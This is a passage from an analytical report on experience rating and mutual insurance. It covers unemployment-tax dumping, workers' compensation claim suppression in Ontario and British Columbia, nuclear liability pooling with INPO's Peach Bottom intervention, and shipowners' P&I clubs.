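Coffey and colleagues surveyed all 53 programmes about the period from July 2005 to September 2006. Officials picked out 7,425 possible cases, investigated 1,640 and found 787 violations. They billed employers $102.3 million and had collected $52.5 million. That was about $250,000 for each full-time member of staff, roughly four times the cost of employing one.

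| | Transfers between related companies | Purchases made to get a low rate |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 775 | 12 |
| Average bill | $105,367 | $1,719,932 |
| Share of billed amount collected | 60% | 17% |

Under the rule for related companies, officials need to show only that the companies have the same owners or managers and that the business moved, while under the rule for purchased companies, they have to show why the buyer wanted the company. Purchased shells also take longer to detect because the extra benefit claims arrive later, so the count of 12 cases may understate how common they were.

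No state reported a fine. Other penalties came to about $1.1 million, or 1% of the total billed. To penalise an employer, a state had to prove that the employer had acted knowingly or with reckless disregard for the law, and employers could usually offer a business reason for reorganising. Most of those caught therefore paid only the tax they already owed, with some interest. If the builder in the example had a 50% chance of being caught, he would still expect to keep about half of what he saved. California's officials said that in states that set rates from the balance in an employer's account, a penalty can count as a contribution to that balance, unless the law forbids it, and lower the employer's next tax rate.

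These results come from the first months of enforcement, when 16 states had not yet investigated a case, and Coffey and colleagues thought it was too early to judge whether the act worked. Officials in 51 of the 53 programmes were satisfied with it. One state noticed fewer transfers between commonly owned companies as soon as the federal law took effect, before its own law applied. But both reports came from the agencies that enforced the act, and no one measured how much dumping went undetected.

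The act also did not stop employers from moving payroll across state lines, so several programmes wanted to share information with their neighbours. Employers could still sign up with a professional employer organisation, a firm that handles payroll and staff benefits for small businesses. In 36 programmes this firm could be the legal employer for tax purposes, so its clients paid its rate instead of their own. Some of these firms registered several subsidiaries and sorted clients among them by risk, much as Ohio's sponsors sorted employers into groups.

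### Keeping claims off the record

Ontario's main experience rating scheme for workers' compensation, which began in 1984, was retrospective. The Workplace Safety and Insurance Board (WSIB), which runs the province's fund, compared each firm's claims costs with the average for similar firms and calculated:

rebate or surcharge = rating factor × (actual costs − expected costs)

A firm received a rebate when its actual costs were below its expected costs. The rebate was the difference multiplied by the firm's rating factor, which worked like credibility and rose with the size of the firm's premiums. Suppose a firm has expected costs of $200,000, actual costs of $140,000 and a rating factor of 0.5, so its rebate is $30,000. One more claim, costing $20,000, would reduce the rebate to $20,000, so the firm keeps $10,000 more of its rebate if that claim stays off its record.

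In 2010 the WSIB appointed the law professor Harry Arthurs to review its finances, and he reported in 2012. His chapters on pricing, which the board put online as *Who Pays How Much* (2019), draw on about 50 accounts of abuse from public hearings. Workers said employers had offered them inducements not to report injuries, threatened their jobs, or told them to say the accident had happened elsewhere. Others said they had to return to work before they were fit, or got pointless work until it was too late to secure their claim and then lost their jobs. Arthurs could corroborate only one account. In that case the employer admitted making false statements to the WSIB, which took back the employer's rebate and imposed a surcharge.

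Employers' representatives fairly pointed out that 50 cases were a tiny fraction of all the accidents in the province. Arthurs looked for a better measure but did not find one. In 2009 and 2010 the WSIB investigated 153 employers for suppressing or misreporting claims and won 96 convictions against 49 of them. He thought these figures were a poor guide to how often employers did this, because workers who reported an employer had no legal protection against reprisals, the board did not audit firms to look for hidden claims, and prosecutors had to prove intent beyond reasonable doubt. The board also issued almost 11,000 small penalties in 2008 and about 4,500 in 2010 for missing, late or inaccurate reports, but many of these were probably for oversights.

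In *Experience Rating*, a summary of the review, Arthurs called the evidence of abuse "strong but anecdotal". He added that over 15 years the WSIB had paid out $2.5 billion more in rebates than it had collected in surcharges, although the two were supposed to balance.

British Columbia later commissioned the kind of study that Ontario lacked. In *Estimates of the Nature and Extent of Claim Suppression*, Saunders, Cardoso and O'Grady (2020) distinguish under-claiming, where a worker who seems entitled to benefits does not claim them for whatever reason, from claim suppression, where the employer does something to discourage the claim. They surveyed 699 workers who said they had been injured or made ill by work in the previous three years. Of those who lost at least two days' work, 53.7% did not claim.

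Employers probably caused only a minority of these missing claims. According to the Institute for Work & Health's *Claim suppression study in B.C. finds under-claiming of work injury* (2021), the two most common reasons were that workers didn't know about the benefits or how to apply, and that they thought a claim wasn't worth the time. The researchers estimated that employers used pressure or inducements in 4 to 13% of work injuries. The range is wide partly because suppression can be hard to recognise. About a quarter of the workers who lost two or more days kept their wages through the employer or a sick leave plan. This may be generous or simply convenient, but the institute counts it as suppression if the employer wrongly offers the wages in place of a claim.

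The researchers also had the provincial board's staff examine claims files. In a sample of 1,043 claims that the board had accepted as involving no lost time, the staff looked for signs that the worker had lost time, such as a doctor's report estimating more than six days before the patient could return to work. A second sample contained 601 lost-time claims that the board had rejected or suspended, or that the worker had abandoned. Employers had objected to 179 of these (Petrie, *Selected findings from the Institute from Work and Health Claim Suppression study*). An objection is not in itself evidence of abuse, because false claims also cost other employers money, and experience rating is meant partly to encourage employers to check claims.

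### Fewer injuries or fewer reports

Employers told Arthurs that claims had fallen sharply since Ontario introduced experience rating, and that this showed the policy worked. Workers' representatives replied that the fall might have many causes, including hidden injuries. Researchers cannot settle this from the number of claims alone, so they compare claims that are easy to hide with claims that are not.

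Suppose a group of firms has 10,000 minor injuries and 500 severe ones a year, all of which lead to claims. If the firms become 20% safer in every respect, minor claims fall to 8,000 and severe claims to 400. If they instead hide a fifth of the minor injuries, minor claims still fall to 8,000, but severe claims stay at 500 because injuries such as amputations are hard to hide. Comparing minor and severe claims in this way takes a lot of data, since severe injuries are rare and a small firm may go years without one. It can also mislead, because a real safety improvement may reduce only minor injuries, as when better lifting equipment prevents back strains but not falls from roofs.

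Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2012) made this comparison for firms in Ontario's main scheme from 1998 to 2007. The firms' rating factors ranged from 25% to 100%, so some had much more to gain from a low claims total than others. The table shows how claims differed, on average, with a rating factor 10% higher (for example, 55% instead of 50%).

| Measure, per 100 full-time workers | Difference |
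|---|---|
| All claims | none detectable |
| Claims with lost time | 1.4% lower |
| Claims without lost time | 0.4% higher |
| Days on benefits | 3.7% lower |
| Permanent impairments | none detectable |
| Permanent impairments without lost time | 3.4% higher |
| Denied claims | 4.4% higher |

Firms with more at stake recorded about as many injuries as other firms but classed fewer of them as causing lost work time. If the stronger incentive had made workplaces much safer, permanent impairments should have been lower too. The increase in permanent impairments without lost time is especially hard to explain by improved safety. Some lasting conditions, such as hearing loss, may not cause anyone to miss work, but there is no obvious reason for them to be more common where the rebate is larger.

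However, the comparison may partly reflect firm size, because the rating factor depends on a firm's premiums and size was not among the listed controls. A large firm may find it easier to give an injured roofer a desk job for a week, and it is more likely to have staff who contest claims.

Emile Tompa, who led the study, has also read it more favourably. In Canadian HR Reporter's *Is experience rating hurting prevention efforts?* he took the pattern to mean that injuries were as frequent as before but less severe, with less time off work. In the Institute for Work & Health's *Experience rating focuses on post-injury practices, IWH study suggests*, he concluded that the scheme emphasised what happens after an accident. Both readings could be right. A quick return to suitable work can be good for the worker and is one of the scheme's aims, but claims data cannot distinguish it from the forced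 returns that workers described to Arthurs.

Some evidence is more encouraging. In 2004 the WSIB strengthened the incentive for every firm by raising the lowest rating factor from 25% to 40% and the highest from 90% to 100%. Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation*, followed 21,558 firms through the change. All the claim rates they measured fell, including those for permanent impairment and acute trauma, as one would expect if workplaces had become safer. But the falls were in line with long-term trends, and the change applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

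*A comparative analysis of the financial incentives of two distinct experience-rating programs* (Tompa, McLeod and Mustard, 2016) compared Ontario with British Columbia, which adjusts premiums prospectively. In both provinces, past changes in a firm's premium were associated with its later claims. The effects were smaller but longer-lasting in British Columbia. Employers therefore respond to these prices, but because the study measured claims, the response could be better safety, better concealment, or both.

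Consultants who reviewed the wider literature for Arthurs found modest evidence that experience rating reduces accidents. Many of the same studies concluded that it probably encourages employers to suppress claims. On this evidence, experience rating probably prevents some injuries, shortens some absences and leads employers to hide some claims, but none of these studies can show the proportions.

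### Pricing claims without taxing reports

The rating formula itself gives employers a reason to hide claims. In the Ontario example, a $20,000 claim costs the employer $10,000. The employer can avoid that charge by preventing the injury, or by persuading the worker to accept $3,000 in sick pay and not report it. If the rating factor were 1, either would avoid a $20,000 charge. Because the price depends on reported claims, a stronger incentive to prevent injuries is also a stronger incentive to hide them. Arthurs concluded that regulators need to strengthen enforcement as they strengthen the incentive.

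An insurer could avoid much of the problem by counting only severe injuries, but these are so rare that most members' records would reflect luck. NCCI's formula gives extra weight to the first part of each claim, so it relies heavily on small claims, which are the easiest to hide. It gives low weight to claims for medical bills alone, which makes them cheaper for employers to report, but the insurer loses some useful information.

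Arthurs recommended basing more of the price on what employers do to prevent accidents, such as training, and limiting experience rating to employers that take part in prevention programmes. Rewarding training has its own risk, as Ohio's unread safety plans showed. He also wanted employers that broke the law to lose their rebates for one to five years and face penalties of up to three times their annual premium. The less likely an employer is to be caught, the larger the penalty has to be to deter it.

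Employers are much more likely to be caught when someone else also reports. Employers that dumped their tax records still had to list the same workers in their wage reports, so the states could find them by computer. Reviewers in British Columbia could question an employer's account when a doctor's report contradicted it. If an employer persuades a worker not to claim at all, the insurer may have no file to check.

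After Arthurs reported, the WSIB began reviewing how it classifies employers, sets premiums and applies experience rating, according to its *Rate Framework (Archived)*. A later review for Ontario's labour ministry recommended that the board keep up a "statistically relevant number" of audits for claim suppression, according to Mondaq's *Ontario Ministry of Labour Releases WSIB Review Report*. If the board chose the employers at random and its auditors interviewed their workers, the audits could also show how often employers hide injuries, which prosecutions cannot.

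## Nuclear power: reactor owners who insure one another

Employers in Ontario had enough injuries that some could hide a few, but reactor accidents that harm the public are so rare that an owner has no claims record to hide and an insurer has almost no data for calculating a modifier. American reactor owners still share the cost of accidents and inspect one another's plants. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires them to pay jointly for harm to the public. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual, insures their own sites. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which they founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, inspects and rates their plants.

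### Who pays for a nuclear accident

In the 1950s, supporters of nuclear power argued that companies would not build commercial reactors without a limit on their liability, and Congress provided one. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2024) explains that the owner of a reactor accepts all liability for nuclear damage to the public and gives up most of its legal defences after a severe release of radiation. In return, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, protects the owner against damages above the limit. Trout finds that insurance reduces harm most under rules like these, which put the whole liability on one party.

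The limit equals the insurance that the industry can supply. NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts:

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies | $500 million |
| Retrospective premiums | The owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme, equally per reactor | $158 million per reactor, about $15 billion in all |
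| Surcharge | The same owners | $7.9 million per reactor, about $750 million in all |
| Anything more | Congress decides after the accident | No fixed amount |

Owners buy the first layer of insurance in advance for each site, regardless of how many reactors it has. They pay for the second layer only after an accident, through a levy. If an accident did $5 billion of damage to the public, private insurers would pay $500 million and the owners would divide the remaining $4.5 billion, or $47.4 million per reactor. The company that caused the accident would pay the same amount per reactor as the others.

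No owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year for one accident, so a full charge of $158 million would take more than six years to collect. The Congressional Research Service points out that the annual cap protects owners from a sudden burden and may delay payment to victims.

The charge has grown since Congress renewed the act in 2005, when it was $95.8 million per reactor, with no more than $10 million due in a year, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99*. The number of reactors has since fallen from 103 to 95, but the total available from the owners has risen from roughly $9.9 billion to $15 billion. The NRC raises the caps for inflation every five years, most recently by about 21%, from $131 million to $158 million per reactor (Federal Register, 2023). In 2024 Congress extended the act to 31 December 2065, an extension of 40 years compared with 20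 the previous time, according to Morgan Lewis' *Congress Gives 40-Year Extension for Price-Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework* (2024).

Even $16 billion would not cover the worst accidents. Damages from the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, have exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports. The Congressional Research Service calculated in 2024 that the limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.3 billion, counting each reactor separately. By law, owners are not liable for damages above the limit. Critics call this a subsidy because owners do not pay the full expected cost of a catastrophe. Supporters reply that victims are assured of money that an ordinary lawsuit might not provide.

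A levy charged after an accident tempts owners to default, and the NRC has taken unusual care to prevent this. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, each owner must show every year that it could pay, for example with a letter of credit, government securities in escrow, or accounts showing that enough spare cash would be available within three months. If an owner fails to pay, the NRC may pay on its behalf and take a lien on its property. An owner that can afford to repay the NRC but does not do so within 120 days of notice faces a 30-day suspension of its licence and may then lose it. Suspending or revoking the licence makes repayment harder, because a reactor that is not running earns nothing towards the debt.

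These rules are untested because no accident has used up the first layer. When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, private insurers had $140 million of cover. They paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs over the next 24 years. They also advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and asked them to return what they did not spend. Some families sent money back, several thousand dollars in total.

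### What an equal charge rewards

Suppose better maintenance would halve one reactor's yearly chance of a $5 billion accident, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. (The odds are invented for the example.) The expected damage to the public falls by $2.5 million a year. Private insurers save $250,000 of this, and the remaining $2.25 million is split equally across all 95 reactors. A company with a single reactor therefore saves only about $24,000 a year, while the owners of the other 94 save more than $2.2 million. If the maintenance costs $100,000 a year, the retrospective premium gives the company too little reason to do it.

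A company with 20 reactors would save about $474,000 a year from the same improvement, because it pays 20 of the 95 shares. The equal charge therefore encourages care mainly among companies that own many reactors.

Because the charge is equal per reactor, the amount an owner owes also depends on what counts as a reactor. A plant with six 120-megawatt reactors counts as one, so its owner would owe at most $165.9 million including the surcharge, instead of $995.6 million. Reactors below 100 megawatts pay no retrospective premium at all. The company NuScale has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors, and the plant's owner would need only one private policy of at most $74 million. The federal government would pay for damage above that policy, up to a total of $560 million. Small reactors may well be safer, and there is no evidence that NuScale chose 77 megawatts to avoid the premium,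 but the rule would let a designer do so.

Premiums in the private layer come closer to reflecting each plant's risk. American Nuclear Insurers adjusts a plant's premium by an engineering rating factor, which depends on the plant's condition and operation. In a blog post on what AI could learn from nuclear insurance, Reddy credits the insurers' engineers with inspecting plants independently and sending safety recommendations to their owners. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the $500 million limit. If the factor could move that premium by 20% either way, the best-rated plant would pay $440,000 a year less than the worst-rated one. That difference is about 18 times what the single-reactor company saved on its retrospective premiums.

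Neither amount is large for a power company. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running at full power and selling electricity at $30 per megawatt-hour brings in $720,000 a day, so losing one day's output costs more than a year's difference in premium. A serious accident would destroy the owner's plant, which gives the owner a much stronger reason to avoid one than its liability premium does.

Insurers have good reason to rate reactors by inspection instead of by past injuries. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the official inquiry into the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, reports that the oil company BP could point to a fall of about 75% in its injuries and spills since 1999. In the same period, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Investigators found that managers had measured and rewarded the prevention of slips and other personal injuries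 but neglected the upkeep of dangerous equipment. BP's drilling record in the Gulf of Mexico was also reportedly excellent until the Deepwater Horizon exploded there, so a formula based on claims would have given BP a discount.

### The mutual and the inspectors

After Three Mile Island, the NRC worried that an owner might be unable to pay for cleaning up its own site. It now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for each site, enough to stabilise a damaged reactor and decontaminate the site. Only NEIL currently sells this cover. According to the rating agency AM Best, quoted in Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), NEIL underwrites essentially all the property insurance of American nuclear utilities.

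NEIL's members own it and pay their premiums in advance, so they have an interest in one another's precautions. NEIL does pass some of the risk to ordinary insurance companies, which reinsure part of its property business through a pool run by American Nuclear Insurers.

INPO does not sell insurance. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, speaking for INPO, calls it a "self-regulator". Utilities fund it, and their chief executives sit on its board. It aims for higher standards than the law requires and examines matters the NRC usually leaves alone, such as how well a company's headquarters manages its plants.

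INPO teams inspect each plant, present their findings to the company's senior executives at an exit meeting and rate the plant on a scale where 5 is the lowest. Plants with poor ratings get follow-up visits, called progress checks. INPO keeps the ratings confidential, but the chief executives of member companies meet and learn how their plants compare, so a bad rating embarrasses executives in front of peers whose opinions probably matter to them.

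NEIL requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. A company that left INPO would therefore risk losing the property cover its licence requires, which no other insurer currently sells. This is the first arrangement described so far in which a member would find it very hard to benefit from the industry's reputation while refusing inspections.

INPO still attracts new members. In July 2026, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor developer to join, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

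### Peach Bottom

The best-documented test of INPO's influence began in December 1984, when its inspectors found clear signs of decline at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant with two operating reactors. They told the chief executive and the chief operating officer of Philadelphia Electric, which ran the plant. The history is known in unusual detail because INPO's president, Zack Pate, described it in a confidential letter to a committee of the company's board. A company executive forwarded the letter to the NRC in January 1988 (Austin (1988) is the covering letter).

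INPO scheduled its next inspection early, for December 1985, and gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low". According to the *Peach Bottom Chronology* by Three Mile Island Alert, a local watchdog group, INPO found 431 shortcomings, 141 of them in staff performance. The company's managers were so defensive at the exit meeting that INPO sent a special letter about it. In April 1986 Pate met the two executives privately after an error in handling control rods, which slow or stop the nuclear reaction. Similar errors had happened at other plants, but Peach Bottom's operators had not been trained on them.

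The NRC had noticed the same problems. According to its records, it fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for violations that it attributed to inattention and a "generally complacent attitude" among the operations staff. In its own assessment of the plant, it also criticized managers for being defensive. That autumn the NRC's chairman spoke privately to the company's chief executive.

INPO inspected again in October 1986, saw some improvement and raised the rating to 4. On 31 March 1987, less than five months after the exit meeting, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down following reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The company's investigation found allegations that nearly all the control room operators had slept or been inattentive at some time in the preceding months. Some had played video games. The small rise in the rating suggests that a visiting inspector can miss what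 happens on a night shift, although INPO had correctly identified bad management as the underlying fault.

The company then asked INPO to form a panel of five people from the industry to help it recover. The panel and INPO told the executives that the trouble began at headquarters. The executives blamed the plant, and in August they sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly consulting the panel. Pate warned the board committee that the plan might well persuade the NRC to let the reactors restart, but that any improvements were unlikely to last.

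At a public meeting in September, the NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, rebuked the company's leaders. A spokesman quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) called it the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard Zech give. According to Pate, the chief operating officer had expected about that reaction and saw the meeting as one more hurdle.

INPO inspected the plant that month and lowered its rating to 5 again. In October, when INPO's team presented the results of a separate review of headquarters, the chief executive asked why they were telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to show INPO the records of its internal investigation, and relented only after Pate argued at length that INPO had a right to know the facts. The records included a report that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time.

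Pate sent his letter to the board committee on 11 January 1988. According to an NRC transcript, the company had a new chairman and chief executive, Joseph Paquette, by the time it reported to the NRC on its preparations to restart the reactors. In July, Stello's *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (1988) set out the NRC staff's proposed penalties for the company and for individual shift operators.

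Peer pressure did not work quickly. For 27 months INPO tried inspections, low ratings and private meetings, and the executives promised improvements without changing how they ran the plant. INPO's letter to the board seems to have carried more weight, but the NRC had already closed the plant, which was earning nothing, so it is hard to say how much the letter added. The NRC was slow too. It waited nine months after its own harsh assessment, and it acted on evidence that operators were sleeping rather than on evidence of bad management.

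### Whether owners had to pay in advance

Trout argues that reactor owners began to regulate one another because of the way they pay for insurance. In 1975 Congress added a layer of retrospective premiums, which made all owners liable for an accident at any plant. According to Trout, this did not lead to effective self-regulation, which came only after the owners had suffered an accident and were paying premiums in advance.

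Reddy interprets the same history in the opposite way, arguing that shared liability gave every owner a stake in the others' safety, and that INPO emerged partly because owners realised that someone else's negligence could cost them money. The blog post offers no documents from the founders to support this.

The earlier example gives Reddy's view some support. If one plant halved its chance of a $5 billion accident, an owner with one reactor would save only about $24,000 a year, too little to justify sending its own inspectors to a rival's plant. But if all 95 plants halved their risk, the same owner would save about $2.25 million a year, as would each of the others. A jointly funded inspectorate could well be worth the cost to all of them. Each would still prefer the others to pay for it, and the 1975 law did nothing to solve this free-riding problem.

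The dates also weaken Trout's evidence. Congress passed the amendment in 1975, but the insurance policy that puts the levy into effect, reproduced in the Code of Federal Regulations, began on 1 August 1977. The owners therefore had about 20 months of collective liability under that policy to organise themselves before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. They might never have organised without an accident, but 20 months is too short to show this.

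An older mutual may be evidence against the other half of the claim, about premiums paid in advance. Utilities reportedly formed it in 1973 to insure their nuclear property. If so, some owners were already prepaying premiums to their own insurer six years before Three Mile Island without creating anything like INPO, so prepayment was not enough by itself. Trout could answer that the mutual covered damage to plants and not harm to the public, or that it had too few members to influence the whole industry. Both answers are possible, but either would make the claim one about the insurer's scope and membership.

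The Three Mile Island accident better explains the timing. Before 1979, owners could easily assume they would never have to pay a levy after a disaster. Trout lists optimism among the biases that insurance can correct, and a premium due every year is harder to ignore than a levy that may never come due. The accident corrected that optimism across the whole industry at once. It also frightened the public and brought stricter regulation, which affected owners who had done nothing wrong.

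Prepayment may have mattered more for keeping the system going after the shock of the accident wore off. NEIL could tie its premiums to INPO's ratings every year, whereas owners pay nothing into the retrospective layer until there is an accident, and then all pay the same amount. This part of Trout's argument holds even if the accident, rather than the premiums, led to INPO's creation. One industry with one serious accident isn't enough evidence to separate the two causes.

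### Plant performance and the conditions behind it

INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, and Pate, by then its chairman emeritus, told the oil spill commission in August 2010 how self-regulation had transformed safety and performance in the nuclear industry, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. The record since 1979 is certainly good. No other American reactor accident has come near the cost of Three Mile Island, which stayed within the first layer of insurance.

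But the record does not show how much of this was due to INPO. Serious accidents were also rare before 1979, so decades without one are weak evidence about a modest change in risk. The government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and created a separate enforcement office within the NRC. A better test would compare plants with similar equipment and regulators but different inspectors. The United States offers no such comparison because its reactor owners joined INPO at about the same time.

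Secrecy has made independent evaluation harder. Confidentiality encourages staff to talk freely to inspectors, because their remarks will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and it lets executives hear harsher criticism. But at Peach Bottom it also kept the public from learning for more than two years that INPO thought the plant was badly run. In February 1988 the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania (1988) asked the NRC for formal public hearings. It argued that INPO's report revealed many incidents of misconduct that the company had concealed, and that only hearings would let the state obtain internal documents and question staff under oath.

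Most reactor owners were also local monopolies, an advantage few industries share. They sold electricity in separate territories, so a company could explain its mistakes to the others without losing customers to them. Chemical manufacturers compete with one another, and their programme, Responsible Care, was weaker. AI developers also compete, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests a dedicated mutual for them.

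INPO also relies on the NRC, which, unlike INPO, can close a plant. The oil spill commission reached a similar view about offshore drilling. It thought that chief executives could press one another to improve, but that the industry would not reduce its risks enough without effective government oversight, and that the government could not do so alone.

Government inspection of reactors may soon shrink. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, reported for CNN that NRC staff had proposed cutting annual inspection hours by 40%, including cuts of 56% for emergency preparedness, 48% for security, 38% for radiation protection and 30% for reactor safety. The NRC would keep its resident inspectors, usually two at each plant. The commissioners had not yet voted on the proposal when the article appeared in March.

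Jeremy Groom, acting head of the NRC office that oversees reactors, defended the cuts by saying that inspections in several of these areas find little because owners have largely taken control of those areas. An NRC employee told Nilsen that inspectors had found significant safety problems the plants had missed. Inspections may find little because the plants are safe, or because owners fix problems when they expect an inspector. Allison MacFarlane, a former NRC chair, pointed to Fukushima, where regulators had let the operator inspect itself and the operator overlooked problems that the earthquake and tsunami exposed. The NRC employee did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident, but did expect inspectors to miss things and more inspectors to leave.

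## Shipowners' mutual clubs: rules against leaving with debts unpaid

Shipowners can choose among twelve mutuals and change every February, whereas American reactor owners can buy property cover for their sites from only one insurer. The mutuals can bill their members for more money years after a claim arose, so an owner that expects a large bill has a reason to leave before it arrives.

Shipowners' mutual clubs, called Protection and Indemnity (P&I) clubs, cover what a shipowner owes to other people, such as injured crew and passengers, cargo owners, ports with damaged equipment and victims of oil spills. Commercial insurers usually cover damage to the ship itself. Six British clubs first agreed to share large claims in 1899, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 12 April 1999*, which ruled on whether the clubs' agreements broke European competition law.

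The clubs now work together as the International Group of P&I Clubs, which says they cover about 87% of the world's ocean-going tonnage. Intelligent Insurer's *International Group signs off reinsurance cover for 2026/27* (2025) put the share at about 90%. In the year to February 2025 the clubs charged $5.3 billion in premiums, according to the broker Georg Duncker's *P&I Report 2025/2026* (2026). Their shared claims reached a record that year, partly because a container ship had brought down a bridge in Baltimore. The clubs lost $354.7 million on insurance but earned $642.5 million on investments.

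### How the clubs pay a large claim

Suppose a ship causes an accident for which its owner has to pay $4 billion, enough to reach every layer of the clubs' cover. Gard's *Reinsurance arrangements for the 2026 policy year* (2025), a notice from one of the twelve clubs, lists the layers for the year that began in February 2026.

| Part of the claim | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | The owner's own club, as its retention | $10 million |
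| $10 million to $100 million | All the clubs, through their pool | $90 million |
| $100 million to $2.35 billion | Reinsurers, under a contract that the clubs buy jointly | $2.25 billion |
| $2.35 billion to $3.35 billion | Reinsurers, under a further joint policy | $1 billion |
| Above $3.35 billion | The members of all the clubs, through an overspill call | $650 million |

The clubs keep more of the risk than the table shows. They own Hydra, a group captive insurer in Bermuda, which reinsures the part of the pool above $30 million and also bears the first $103.6 million of each year's losses in the lowest reinsurance layer. If this were the first large claim of the year, outside reinsurers would pay about $2.15 billion of the $2.25 billion. Each club has its own account in Hydra, which can't be used to pay the other clubs' debts.

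Owners pay for the reinsurance by the ton, at a rate that depends on the type of ship. For 2026/27, a ship of 100,000 gross tons pays $57,510 if it carries dry cargo, $102,370 if it carries containers and $314,720 if it carries passengers. The clubs adjust these rates to each type's past claims on the reinsurance. After the Baltimore accident, the cost rose for every type of ship, according to West P&I's *Group Reinsurance Rates 2025/26*. A year later the rate for container ships rose another 15%, while the other rates fell or stayed the same. An individual ship's record doesn't affect the rate, which is reasonable for accidents this rare.

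The last $650 million would come from shipowners who had nothing to do with the accident. Under the 1999 rules, an overspill call could cost each ship up to 2.5% of the maximum liability that a 1976 treaty sets for a ship of its tonnage. West P&I told its members in *Overspill Call Protection (1999)* that together they could owe about $167 million for a single claim, or 7.5% of the largest possible overspill. At 7.5%, their share of the $650 million would be about $49 million. The overspill layer ends when the whole claim reaches about $9 billion, according to Afroze's *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (2026), which proposes pools for AI companies modelled on the clubs.

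Like the retrospective premium for reactors, the overspill call does not depend on how careful each owner was. No claim had reached the overspill layer by 1999, and only one or two a year had reached the reinsurers. Between 1985 and 1995, 99% of claims by number and 82% by value were paid entirely by the owner's own club, which then covered the first $5 million of each claim. The other members of an owner's club therefore bear most of the cost of its accidents, and the other clubs share the cost of only the few large ones.

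### Leaving before the bill arrives

A club can't know what a year's claims will cost until long after the year ends, because injury and pollution cases take time to settle. It therefore charges each owner an advance call at the start of the year and, if the money runs short, a supplementary call, typically three years later.

If a club of 100 equal owners collects $100 million and later finds that it needs $130 million, each owner owes another $300,000. If 20 of them have since joined other clubs and refuse to pay, the remaining 80 owe $375,000 each, which gives them a stronger reason to leave too. The owners that left are still legally liable for the years they were members, but the club would have to collect from companies that may be registered anywhere in the world and no longer need its cover.

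The clubs solve this by charging owners when they leave. The International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group Agreement 2023* (2023), a contract that all the clubs have signed, lets a club demand a release call from an owner that moves a ship to another club. The release call is a percentage of the owner's expected premium for each year that the club has not yet closed. Paying it ends the owner's liability for supplementary calls. In 2026 West P&I set its percentages at 7.5% for 2024/25 and 15% for each of the next two years. At those rates, an owner with expected premiums of $1 million a year would pay $375,000 to leave in February 2027.

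Instead of paying the release call, an owner can offer a bank guarantee for no more than that amount. The club then collects only if it later makes a supplementary call, so an owner that expects no further calls will usually prefer the guarantee.

If the percentage is too low, members can leave cheaply before the bill for a bad year arrives, and those who stay pay the difference. If it is too high, members can't afford to leave, so clubs had an interest in setting it too high. According to the broker Willis Towers Watson's *Release calls*, a number of clubs used release calls as a commercial penalty for leaving until a 2013 amendment to the agreement dealt with the problem.

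Each club must now publish its percentages at least once a year and explain them. It must base them on actuarial estimates of particular risks, such as the risk that it has set aside too little for old claims. An owner that objects can ask a committee to check whether the club applied the same percentage to all members in similar circumstances. Willis Towers Watson reported that average release calls had fallen for seven years in a row.

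Release calls do not cover overspill calls. An owner that leaves still owes its part of any overspill for the years it was a member, but the agreement doesn't require it to give security for the debt. Under the 1999 rules, a club could subtract from its contribution whatever it couldn't realistically recover from its own members. This protects a club from paying for defaulters, but the club with the claim may receive less than the full amount. The NRC, by contrast, makes reactor owners prove every year that they could pay their levy.

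### Taking a bad record to a cheaper club

An owner that has paid its debts may still want to switch clubs to escape its claims record. Suppose its ships cause on average $400,000 of small claims a year and $100,000 of claims large enough to be shared through the pool. Its club quotes $500,000. A rival that bears 8% of all pooled claims could quote $410,000 and expect to cover its own costs, because the other clubs would pay $92,000 of the $100,000. If every club priced ships this way, the pool would run short and all would have to make supplementary calls.

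The agreement therefore limits what a new club may charge. Before it quotes for a ship insured by another club, it must ask that club for the owner's claims record and the premium it charges. The old club needs the owner's consent to send the record, and normally has five working days to do so. If the owner refuses, the new club is not allowed to insure the ship.

If the owner and the new club sign a binding contract by 30 September, almost five months before cover starts, the new club may charge any premium that is not "unreasonably low". If they sign later, it may not charge less than the old club unless a committee finds the old club's premium unreasonably high. The committee has three members, one chosen by each club and one independent. Offering free or cheap insurance for other risks counts as a price cut.

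In 2019 the clubs shortened the limit to 12 months from the date the ship joins, according to the International Group of P&I Clubs' *International Group publishes a revised Agreement* (2019). They also introduced a faster procedure for disputes, in which one adjudicator decides within days based on a complaint of no more than two pages.

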